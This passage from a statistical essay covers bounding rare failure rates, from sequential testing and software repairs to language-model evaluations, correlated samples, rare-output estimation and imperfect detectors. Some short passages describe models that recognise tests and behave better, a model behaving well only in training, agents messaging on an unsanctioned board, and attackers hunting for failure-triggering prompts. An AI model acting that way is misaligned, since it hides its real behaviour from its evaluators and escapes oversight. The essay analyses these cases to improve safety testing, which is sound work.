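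Sampling until a fixed number of failures also removes the sawtooth in coverage. If sampling stops at the first failure, on trial N, then Np has nearly the same exponential distribution for every small p, so an interval's coverage hardly depends on p. Coverage is very close to 95% for the exact interval, 88.8% for the Jeffreys interval and 78.1% for the uniform-prior interval. The last two fall short mostly because their lower limits are too high when the first failure comes early. Their one-sided 95% upper bounds are conservative, with coverage of 98.0% and 99.1%.

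Stopping a test after a fixed number of failures sets the relative precision in advance, without a guess at the failure rate p. *Efficient estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms* (Mendo, 2026) uses this idea to compare two rare rates. The method picks one of two populations at random, takes a trial from it, and repeats until a failure occurs. The failure comes from the first population with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂), so a series of such failures can be used to estimate the ratio of the two rates. To estimate the ratio with a root-mean-square error of at most 20%, the method needs on average 27/p₁ + 25/p₂ trials from each population. For two software versions that each fail once in 10,000 trials, that is about 520,000 trials per version. However, the length of the test is not known beforehand, and a system that never fails would keep it running forever.

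### Looking at the data repeatedly

Many testers check the results as they arrive and stop when the upper bound is low enough. For a target of 1 in a million with the uniform prior, a tester would first check after 3.0 million trials. If there had been one failure by then, the tester would continue to 4.7 million trials. A second failure would extend the test to 6.3 million, and each further failure would extend it again.

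A system with a failure rate just above 1 in a million has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first check. Its chance of passing by the second check is 7.6%, and by the sixth, at 10.5 million trials, 12.8%. With no limit on the number of checks, a system exactly at the target rate is certain to pass eventually, though it may take an enormous number of trials. Each bound has about 95% coverage for a test of fixed length, but the tester reports whichever bound looks best.

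The posterior at the moment of stopping is still correct if the prior is correct. If p came from the uniform distribution, at least 95% of the systems that pass in this way would have a failure rate below the target. This guarantee holds on average over the prior, and its weakness is that few real systems resemble draws from that prior.

A confidence sequence is a rule that gives an interval after every trial, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain p. The simplest one-sided version uses the upper bound 3/n until the first failure and then keeps the last value. The bound is wrong only if the system completes more than 3/p trials before its first failure. This has a probability of 5% no matter how often the tester looks, so repeated looks don't reduce the coverage when the test ends at the first failure.

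To keep learning after a failure, the tester can choose a prior in advance and compute, for each possible p,

R(p) = (probability of the record averaged over the prior)/(probability of the record at p)

Before the first trial, R(p) is 1. If p is the true rate, the expected value of this ratio after the next trial always equals its current value. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 then implies that the chance of the ratio ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester reports all values of p for which the ratio is below 20. A poor choice of prior can make the intervals wider but can't undermine their coverage.

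With a Beta(1, m) prior and no failures, the upper limit is approximately

ln[20(m + n)/m]/n

The table compares this with the Clopper-Pearson upper limit, which is valid for a single look at a planned sample size. All values are multiplied by n.

| Trials without a failure | Clopper-Pearson, one look | Sequence with Beta(1, 10,000) prior | Sequence with uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.69 | 3.69 | 12.2 |
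| 100,000 | 3.69 | 5.39 | 14.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.69 | 7.61 | 16.8 |

The Beta(1, 10,000) prior suits a test of around 10,000 trials, where the tester can check the results after every trial without raising the upper limit for a failure-free record. After one failure in 10,000 trials, the sequence gives an interval of 0.013 to 6.21 per 10,000, about 12% wider than the Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.025 to 5.57. The difference is larger far from the planned length, and after a million failure-free trials the upper limit is about twice the Clopper-Pearson limit. The uniform prior does much worse throughout because it spreads its probability over failure rates far above those of a reliable system.

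### After a repair or an update

Each of these calculations assumes that p stays the same, but developers usually repair a safety system after it fails. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) examines a case from the assessment of a nuclear reactor's protection software. The software had to complete about 4,600 demands without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. One proposal was to repair any fault that appeared and restart the same test, ignoring the earlier demands.

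Restarting the test after each failure and repair discards the evidence that the software failed, although it seems strict. If the repairs left the true failure rate at 1 in 1,000, the software would have a 1% chance of passing each attempt and a 50% chance of passing within 69 attempts. Littlewood and Wright instead keep the failures in the record. They compare two forms of the requirement, both of which are met after 4,602 demands if nothing fails.

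| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% probability that p is below 1 in 1,000 | Total demands for a 90.2% chance of 500 more without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,450 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 14,298 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 19,147 |

If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the system needs 5,635 further failure-free demands to meet the first requirement. If it comes on demand 4,602, the system needs only 2,033 more, so the second test is easier than the first. The requirement based on future demands always makes the next test harder, and after one failure the system needs at least 4,848 more failure-free demands to meet it. Littlewood and Wright prefer this requirement for that reason, and because an operator cares more about the chance of getting through the next year than about a bound on p.

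Neither version gives credit for a successful repair, which is cautious, but both assume that a repair never makes the software worse. Littlewood and Wright concede that this isn't cautious enough, since a bad repair could raise the failure rate by any amount. They leave open how to model such repairs.

An assessor can instead state how likely it is that the change did no harm. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) studies such claims, including the argument that a system is "proven in use". Zhao and colleagues add a confidence φ that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. Their approach doesn't need a full prior for how the two rates are related, unlike the borrowing methods described earlier.

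The worst prior for two failure-free records divides its probability among three cases. With probability 1 − φ, the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the target. With probability 1 − θ, both versions just miss the target. With the remaining probability, θ + φ − 1, both versions exactly meet the engineering goal. If θ + φ is 1 or less, this third, favourable case has zero probability, and the old record supports no claim about the new version.

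In the driving example, with θ = 0.9, suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm (φ = 1), the new version needs no further testing to show that it matches human drivers. With φ = 0.99 it needs 19 million miles without a fatality, and with φ = 0.8 it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than the 69 million the old version needed starting from zero, because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met the strict goal, but for the new version has confidence only in how it compares with the old one.

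A longer failure-free record for the old version raises confidence in both versions at first, but it can eventually lower confidence in the new one. Once the record is long enough, the best explanation is that the old version is almost perfect, and the worst-case prior pairs that version with a bad successor. The mileage required of the new version then grows in proportion to the old version's record.

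An assessor can avoid these judgements by counting only the trials since the last change, but frequent updates then keep each record short. If developers replace a system after every 100,000 trials, no version's own record can support a 95% upper bound below 3 in 100,000.

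## Counting trials for a deployed language model

A popular language model can complete 100,000 trials in a few seconds. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* reports that OpenAI's latest official figure for ChatGPT is more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second. At that volume, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 replies means 250,000 failures a day, and a rate of 1 in a million means 2,500. The real numbers may be higher, since Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) already put daily messages above 3 billion.

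Testers can check only a tiny part of the model's traffic. By the rule of three, 10,000 replies without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, which is still consistent with up to 750,000 failures a day. Testers would need 7.5 billion replies without a failure, or three full days of traffic, to show that the model fails less than once a day on average. These figures assume that each reply is an independent trial and that the test prompts resemble real ones.

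### What counts as one trial

A language model's failure rate could be measured per token (a word or piece of a word), reply, conversation, task or user. The choice greatly changes the number of trials. ICT Business' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* reports that developers use OpenAI's models to process more than 15 billion tokens a minute through its programming interface, or about 22 trillion a day. A rate of 1 failure per million tokens would mean about 22 million failures a day from this use alone.

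Choosing a smaller unit can make the same evidence look stronger. Suppose testers run 10,000 conversations of 5,000 tokens each and see no failures. They could report an upper bound of 6 in 100 million per token, but over 5,000 tokens that is the same as 3 in 10,000 per conversation. The bound per conversation doesn't apply if real conversations are longer than the test ones. At the same rate per token, the bound for a task of 500,000 tokens would be about 3%, and the rate per token may rise as a task goes on.

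Counting users shows how failures are distributed. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users*, reports more than a billion users, so 2.5 billion daily messages come to about 900 per user per year. At one failure per million messages, there would be roughly 900,000 failures a year. If these were spread randomly across users, they would affect about 1 user in 1,100, nearly always only once. If they were concentrated among people in one unusual situation, with perhaps ten failures each, they would affect only 90,000 users but might harm each of them much more.

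What counts as one trial should match the harm. A single reply is a sensible trial if the failure is giving dangerous instructions, while a whole task is better for an agent that might delete someone's files. A trial should also be the unit that the testers sampled independently, so if they sampled conversations, 20 replies from one conversation are not 20 independent trials. Separate agents may not give independent trials either, because they can communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI's agents doing this on an unsanctioned message board.

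### Repeated samples from the same prompt

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Testers often collect more data with little extra effort by sampling many replies to each prompt. Suppose they sample 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and none fails. If they treat the replies as 100,000 independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.00003.

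Replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Let p be the failure rate and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two replies to one prompt. If one reply fails, the probability that the other fails is p + ρ(1 − p), which is close to ρ when failures are rare.

With m replies per prompt, the variance of the number of failures for one prompt is

mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the factor by which dependence increases the variance. Dividing the total number of replies by this factor gives the effective number of trials. For J prompts it is

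n_eff = Jm/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 prompts, 100 replies each and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 30.7 and the effective number of trials is about 3,260. The upper bound rises from 0.00003 to about 0.0009.

| Within-prompt correlation ρ | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound with no failures, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 50,300 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 9,170 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 3,260 | 9.2 |
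| 1 | 1,000 | 30 |

Sampling more replies to the same prompts soon adds little. At ρ = 0.3, ten replies per prompt give about 2,700 effective trials and 100 give 3,260, and the number can't exceed 3,333 however many replies are sampled. Drawing 100,000 different prompts and sampling one reply to each would instead give 100,000 effective trials whatever the value of ρ, provided the prompts were independent. That is doubtful if one template generated them all.

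The formula matches the variance of the failure count, but a zero-failure bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures, which ρ alone doesn't determine. For ρ = 0.3, the worst case is that a few prompts fail 30% of the time and the rest never fail. A hundred replies to a bad prompt would almost certainly include a failure, so a test with no failures limits bad prompts to about 3 in 1,000 and the overall failure rate to 0.3 × 0.003, or 0.0009. If failure rates instead follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, more prompts can fail, so a test is more likely to include one and the bound falls to about 0.0003. The effective number of trials therefore gives a cautious bound if ρ is right.

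### Why a clean record says nothing about the correlation

Testers who see a failure can estimate ρ from how many other replies to that prompt also failed. If nothing fails, they have no such prompt to examine. The 100,000 clean replies fit ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 equally well when p is small enough, so the upper bound could be anywhere from 0.00003 to 0.003.

Suppose 30 of one prompt's 100 replies fail and the other 999 prompts produce no failures. Treating the replies as independent gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 2.0 to 4.3 failures per 10,000 replies. If the testers instead count one bad prompt in 1,000 and assume that bad prompts fail 30% of the time, the interval is 0.08 to 17 per 10,000. It is wider because 30 failures from the same prompt give little more information about the overall rate than one failure would.

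If no failures occur, testers could estimate ρ from a more common kind of failure, such as a minor breach of a style rule, and assume that serious failures cluster to the same degree. That assumption is hard to check. A safer choice is to set ρ = 1 and count only the prompts, which in this example makes the bound a little over three times as high as it is with ρ = 0.3.

Some evidence suggests that high correlations are realistic. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, the models either passed or failed every attempt. If ρ were 0.8 in such a test, 1,650 attempts would be worth only about 200 independent ones. GAIA measures ability, so serious safety failures may cluster more or less than this.

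### Error bars in language-model evaluations

HiBayES is a statistical framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It fits hierarchical models, in which attempts belong to tasks, tasks to subject areas, and so on. For the GAIA data, Luettgau and colleagues drew each task's success rate from a beta distribution whose parameters sum to φ, so the correlation between attempts at the same task is 1/(φ + 1). An ordinary binomial model lacks this variation between tasks and fits badly when most success rates are near 0 or 1.

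Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found a similar pattern in repeated runs of AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and Toolathlon, a test of agents. Allowing for extra variation hardly changed the ranking of the agents, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. So an evaluation can be good enough for choosing the better model and still give a misleading bound on its failure rate.

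Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem. For a proportion, these are Wald intervals. They drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution and, for each one, simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. On a real benchmark of 20 questions, some Wald intervals extended past 0% or 100% and others had zero width. Wilson intervals and credible intervals from a uniform prior did much better.

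The credible intervals did well partly because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior, which guarantees the right average coverage. When they tried other distributions, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as Wald coverage. That is a low standard for rare failures, where Wald coverage can be close to zero. Their results support using credible intervals for ordinary benchmark scores but provide little evidence about how the intervals perform at failure rates near 1 in 10,000.

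In another experiment, Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Clustered standard errors, the usual correction for grouped data, still gave too little coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size, and the simulation again drew its data from that model's own priors.

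With no failures, the upper bound depends heavily on those priors. Bowyer and colleagues' prior gives a 90% chance that the within-group correlation exceeds 0.3, while the HiBayES prior for φ gives about 21%. With a uniform prior on the overall failure rate, the clean record of 1,000 prompts with 100 replies each gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.6 in 1,000 under Bowyer and colleagues' correlation prior and about 1 in 1,000 under the HiBayES one. Both are higher than the bound for a known correlation of 0.3, because the clean record can't rule out much stronger dependence. The other HiBayES priors also need changing for rare failures. In the simplest HiBayES example, a rate of 1 in 10,000 lies about eight standard deviations from the centre of the prior.

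Evaluators have been slow to adopt such methods. Luettgau and colleagues write that most evaluation reports give scores without any measure of uncertainty, and *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* describes hierarchical models as rarely used. These criticisms concern benchmark scores. It is unclear how often laboratories' 2026 system cards gave an upper bound when a test found no failures.

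A reported failure rate of 0% is hard to interpret without the number of prompts, the number of replies to each and the way testers chose the prompts. For the example above, a laboratory could report no failures in 100,000 replies to 1,000 prompts, with a 95% upper bound of 0.3% for prompts of that kind. The bound is high for 100,000 replies without a failure, but it doesn't depend on a guess about ρ.

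### From test prompts to real use

If the mix of prompts in real use differs from the test mix, testers can reweight the results. Let w_c be the share of real use in category c, and p_c the failure rate in that category. The failure rate in use is then

p = Σ w_c p_c

Suppose that 10,000 test prompts produce no failures, but only 100 of them concern medical emergencies, which make up 5% of real use. The 95% upper bound on p is approximately 3 times the largest value of w_c/n_c, where w_c is a category's share of real use and n_c is its number of test prompts. The largest ratio matters because the test is least likely to detect failures in the category it sampled most thinly relative to use. Here the bound is 3 × 0.05/100, or 15 in 10,000, which is five times the unweighted bound of 3 in 10,000. A category that makes up 0.1% of use but is missing from the test could add up to 10 failures per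 10,000 messages.

Weights also matter for ordinary scores. In one HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all questions is about 78%, close to the reasoning score mainly because the reasoning benchmarks have more questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two subjects. Neither figure predicts accuracy in use unless its weights match the mix of questions users ask.

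Reweighting also requires the categories and their shares to stay stable, but both change over time. According to Abdullahi, OpenAI says that people who have used ChatGPT for six months send about 50% more messages a day than when they joined, and use it for about twice as many types of work. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that people over 35 sent a larger share of messages than a year earlier in almost every country. Testers can take a new sample of recent traffic, but if they update the bound every week, they face the problem of repeated looks.

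Adversarial users are harder to include because they search for prompts that make the model fail. An attacker who finds a prompt that causes a failure 1% of the time can send it 100 times and have a 63% chance of at least one failure. The attacker can then publish the prompt, making a rare failure common. The failure rate for such users depends on their skill and persistence, so no random sample of past prompts can reliably bound it.

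A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Suppose it recognises 90% of test prompts and never fails on those. Then only 1,000 of 10,000 clean trials are informative about how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test, and the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test prompt, the trials give no bound on that rate. Clean trials are consistent with either case, so testers need separate evidence of how well the model can tell tests from real use.

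Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss an extreme case, a model that looks for clues about its situation and behaves well only in training. They suggest testing it on a distribution of inputs so broad that every input it might receive in use has at least a small probability. If inputs that trigger a catastrophe have a total probability of 1 in a billion under that distribution, the model's failure rate in the test would also be about 1 in a billion. Testers would then need a way to estimate rates far too small to measure by counting failures.

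### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

Each prompt has its own probability of producing a failure, which can be positive even if every sampled reply was fine. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For a specific output, testers can compute it from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, without waiting for the output to appear. They can then distinguish a prompt with a probability of 1 in 100 million from one with a probability of 1 in 1,000, even though 100 sampled replies to either would probably all be clean.

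Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a larger deployment. They convert each probability q to a score, −ln(−ln q), and assume that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples, predicts this pattern for many distributions. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

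For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The value of −ln q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under the straight-line assumption, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces it by a third again, so the worst prompt in 100,000 would have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. Such forecasts are sensitive to the fitted points. If the probability for the worst prompt in 1,000 were about a third as large, at 3 in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about a sixth as large, at 0.27%.

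In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the value for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error on a base-10 logarithmic scale was 1.7 (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

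They also forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold when almost no test prompts exceeded it. With 1,000 test prompts, the forecasts were off by a factor of about six on average. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled replies repeatedly and checked them for a keyword, because many different wordings can be harmful. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

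A binomial bound from the same 1,000 prompts requires fewer assumptions than the forecast but supports a weaker conclusion. With 95% confidence, at most about 3 in 1,000 prompts from the same source have an elicitation probability above the highest one observed. That could be about 270 of 90,000 prompts, and the bound doesn't show how far their probabilities exceed that maximum. The forecast estimates this from the assumed shape of the tail, but it has no coverage guarantee. Jones and colleagues list adding measures of uncertainty as future work.

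The binomial bound and the forecast both assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the model, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. They expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, but a rare type of prompt absent from the test could have a much higher elicitation probability, which the ten highest scores would not reveal.

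### Estimating outputs that never appear

Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the probability that a random input makes a small language model choose a particular next token. The true rates lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. If the token never appears in that many random samples, the binomial upper bound on its probability is 4.6 in 100,000, which is above every target rate and 46,000 times the smallest.

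Their more successful approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution chosen to make the target token more likely. To correct for that choice, it counts each occurrence of the token as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, where P(x) and Q(x) are the input's probabilities under the original and new distributions. The average is an unbiased estimate of the original rate. The difficulty is finding inputs that produce the token at all, because the estimate is zero if the search finds none.

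Their other approach needs no such inputs. It records the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes just before choosing a token) for a random sample of inputs and splits each set into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This is valid if the two parts are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated.

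Wu and Hilton compared the estimates with rates from 4.3 billion random samples. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by recombining activations and then naive sampling. They still see a need for methods that don't search for failures. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, it is practically impossible to find an input that produces a particular output, but easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random.

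These results are hard to carry over to a deployed model. The test models had one, two or four layers, the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and a failure was a single token. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true rates, partly to deal with estimates of zero. Someone estimating an unknown rate couldn't fit such a formula. The true rates were also uncertain at the low end. A token with a rate of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, and four occurrences give a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.25 to 2.4 per billion.

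In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models without that adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, and recombining activations gave estimates that were too high, especially for those tokens. They propose a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes randomly altered copies of them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass each stage, so nine stages with a 10% pass rate each give an estimate of 1 in a billion.

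The staged method was less biased than recombining activations, but its errors varied more from token to token. It samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, and some of its estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution had the wrong tails. The ranking of the two methods depended on the scoring rule. Recombining activations scored better under Wu and Hilton's rule, which penalises a tenfold underestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. The staged method mostly scored better under rules that penalise the two errors about equally. For a safety claim, estimates that tend to be too high are preferable, but neither method guarantees that its estimate exceeds the true rate.

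Other work from 2026 studies more realistic failures. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Angell and colleagues for estimating how often a given prompt leads to a harmful full-length reply. The method alters the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to recover the original rate. This needs far fewer samples than testing the original model directly. But it estimates the rate for one prompt at a time, so an estimate for the whole deployment still depends on which prompts the testers choose.

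## Failures found by an imperfect detector

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers use a detector to flag possible failures, usually a trained classifier or a second language model used as a judge. The number of flags can differ from the number of failures because the detector raises some false alarms and misses some failures.

### From failures to flags

The detector's sensitivity s is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-positive rate f is the share of non-failures it flags wrongly. Adding the two sources of flags gives the flag rate:

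q = ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose that the failure rate p is 0.0001, and that the detector flags a fraction s = 0.9 of failures and f = 0.001 of non-failures. A million outputs then contain 100 failures, of which the detector flags 90. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 non-failures. The flag rate is 0.109%, about eleven times the failure rate, and 92% of the flags are false because non-failures are so much more common than failures. The newborn's positive screening result was probably a false alarm for the same reason.

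An analyst who treated these 1,090 flags as failures would report a 95% interval of about 10.3 to 11.6 per 10,000, although the true rate is 1 per 10,000. More data would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content. The relative error of the flag rate is

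(q − p)/p = f/p − (1 − s + f)

At worst, a detector with low sensitivity misses every failure, but f/p grows without limit as failures become rarer. False positives also obscure trends. In the example above, halving the failure rate would reduce the number of flags by only 4%, while raising f from 0.0010 to 0.0011 would increase it by 9%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If s and f are known, solving the flag-rate equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

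p̂ = (q̂ − f)/(s − f)

Here q̂ is the observed flag rate. With 1,090 flags in a million outputs, the estimate is 0.00009/0.899, or about 1 in 10,000, as it should be.

The estimate is negative whenever the observed flag rate is below f. In a sample of 10,000 outputs, the detector would produce 10.9 flags on average. Eight flags would give an estimate of −2.2 per 10,000, and the chance of a negative estimate is 35%. Analysts often replace negative estimates with zero, but this doesn't correct the interval. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites earlier work that found substantial undercoverage in this situation.

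A larger sample doesn't help if f is uncertain. Using an estimate of 0.0012 instead of the true 0.001 would make the corrected rate negative even with a million outputs. Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance as

Var(p̂) ≈ [Var(q̂) + p² Var(ŝ) + (1 − p)² Var(f̂)]/(s − f)²

Suppose people have labelled 100 failures and 10,000 non-failures, and the detector flagged 90 of the failures and 10 of the non-failures. The detector is then run on a million unlabelled outputs, where the true failure rate is 1 per 10,000. Uncertainty about the flag rate adds a standard error of about 0.4 per 10,000 to the estimated failure rate, uncertainty about the sensitivity adds 0.03, and uncertainty about the false-positive rate adds 3.5, which is three and a half times the true rate.

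### Priors on all three quantities

A Bayesian analysis gives p, s and f a prior each and combines all the counts. If the detector flags x of n unlabelled outputs, a of A labelled failures and b of B labelled non-failures, the posterior is proportional to the three priors multiplied by

qˣ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˣ × sᵃ(1 − s)ᴬ⁻ᵃ × fᵇ(1 − f)ᴮ⁻ᵇ

with q = ps + (1 − p)f. The estimate can't be negative, because the prior gives no probability to negative values of p, and the uncertainty about s and f carries over to p.

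For the counts above, a uniform prior on p and Jeffreys priors on s and f give a posterior median of 2.6 per 10,000 and a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 6.3 per 10,000. A Jeffreys prior on p lowers the bound to about 5.4. These values are high for a million outputs because of the labelled non-failures. If those non-failures were a random sample of 10,000 outputs in which people found no failures, that sample alone would give an upper bound of 3 per 10,000 by the rule of three.

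### How well the false-positive rate must be known

Even unlimited unlabelled data determine only the flag rate, q. If the detector's sensitivity, s, is 0.9, a flag rate of 0.109% is consistent with a failure rate, p, of 1 in 10,000 and a false-positive rate, f, of 0.001. It is also consistent with a system that never fails if f = 0.00109, and with a system that fails about 12 times in 10,000 if f = 0. To distinguish these cases, an analyst must know f to within about p.

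By the rule of three, showing that the false-positive rate f is below 0.0001 takes 30,000 labelled non-failures with none flagged. A detector with f = 0.001 would flag about 30 of them. Measuring that detector's f to within 0.0001 would take about 380,000 labelled non-failures.

A much better detector, with f = 1 in 100,000, has a 74% chance of producing no flags on 30,000 non-failures. Even that result would barely show that any of its flags are real. With s = 0.9 and p = 0.0001, the detector would flag 1 in 10,000 cases, and an f just under 1 in 10,000 could still explain nearly all of those flags. Showing that at least half were real would take 60,000 non-failures without a flag.

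An upper bound on p doesn't require knowing f. The corrected rate is highest when f is zero, so p can't exceed q/s. In the main example this limit is 12 per 10,000, which is too high by a factor of 12 but still a valid upper bound if s is right.

### Reviewing the flags and a sample of the rest

Reading the flags is a much cheaper way to deal with false positives. In a two-stage design, the detector divides the outputs into flagged and unflagged, and people then review all the flagged ones and a random sample of the others. If they confirm C flags and find j failures among m sampled outputs from the U unflagged ones, the estimated number of failures is

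C + U × j/m

In the example, reviewers read 1,090 flagged outputs and confirm 90 failures. If they make no mistakes, the false-positive rate no longer matters. The reviewers don't know that the 998,910 unflagged outputs contain ten more failures. The table shows what they can conclude if their random sample of those outputs contains no failures.

| Unflagged outputs reviewed | Chance of finding no failures | 95% upper bound on missed failures | Upper bound on failure rate, per 10,000 | Lower bound on share of failures flagged |
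|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 2,990 | 31 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 298 | 3.9 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 35% | 28 | 1.2 | 76% |

Missed failures account for nearly all the uncertainty because each sampled output represents many unread ones. With a sample of 10,000, the reviewers know of 90 failures and must allow for as many as 298 more, although the detector missed only ten.

With the same effort, reviewers could read 11,090 outputs chosen at random. The upper bound would then be 2.7 failures per 10,000 outputs if they found none, 4.3 if they found one and 5.7 if they found two, so the detector hardly improves the upper bound. But it helps them find 90 real failures instead of about one, which gives them a firm lower bound and examples to study.

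Rafe and Das used a design of this kind to count pregnancies mentioned in 5,018,079 police reports of Texas road crashes. A keyword search flagged 6,840 reports, and a model called Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, confirmed 5,333 of them. The model also read 499,306 of the other reports and flagged 45. People checked 42 of these and confirmed 14, which implies that the keyword search missed about 148 cases across the full set of reports. Two-thirds of the checked flags were false, even though the model wrongly flagged only about 6 in 100,000 reports.

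Rafe and Das applied the Rogan-Gladen correction only to the reports found by the keyword search, about 78% of which did mention a pregnancy. They consider the correction invalid for the whole collection, where the rate is about 1 in 1,000. Human checks of 174 keyword matches found no false positives by the model, but they drew its specificity (1 − f) from a Jeffreys posterior instead of treating it as perfect.

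Rafe and Das's final estimate is 5,467 crashes, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577. The estimate assumes the model missed no pregnancies in reports without a keyword. To test that assumption, people read 1,446 reports that the model had not flagged, concentrating on those it came closest to flagging, and found no pregnancies. For reports scored above the model's minimum, Rafe and Das calculate an upper bound of about 133 further cases statewide.

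The other 600 reports they read had the minimum score, as did almost all the unread ones. None of the 600 mentioned a pregnancy, but by the rule of three, that is consistent with as many as about 25,000 missed cases statewide, nearly five times the total estimate. A number that high is very unlikely, because an officer who mentions a pregnancy will usually use one of the keywords. But this argument depends on knowing how people write, and a developer looking for an unfamiliar kind of failure may have no similar knowledge to use.

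Pinterest's method uses a continuous risk score instead of strictly dividing content into flagged and unflagged. Content with a higher score is more likely to be sampled, and the analysis corrects for this by weighting each item by the inverse of its sampling probability. In production, this made violations 6 to 11 times more common in the sample. In a simulation with a true rate of about 0.5%, moderate use of the scores narrowed the interval by 46%. Very strong use made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did, because a few low-score items had very large weights.

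### When the detector misses most failures

If a detector flags none of n outputs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(sn), where s is the detector's sensitivity. For 10,000 outputs, this is 3.3 per 10,000 at a sensitivity of 0.9, and 15 per 10,000 at 0.2. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a sensitivity of about 0.2 for a language-model judge monitoring transaction agents in real use, measured by types of failure rather than individual replies. It concludes that a 0% failure rate from a judge can't bound the true rate without independent human data.

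The Bayesian version leads to the same conclusion. With uniform priors on both p and s, and f fixed at zero, 10,000 outputs without a flag give a 95% upper bound on p of about 61%. The bound is this high because the result could mean either that the outputs contain almost no failures or that the detector misses almost all of them.

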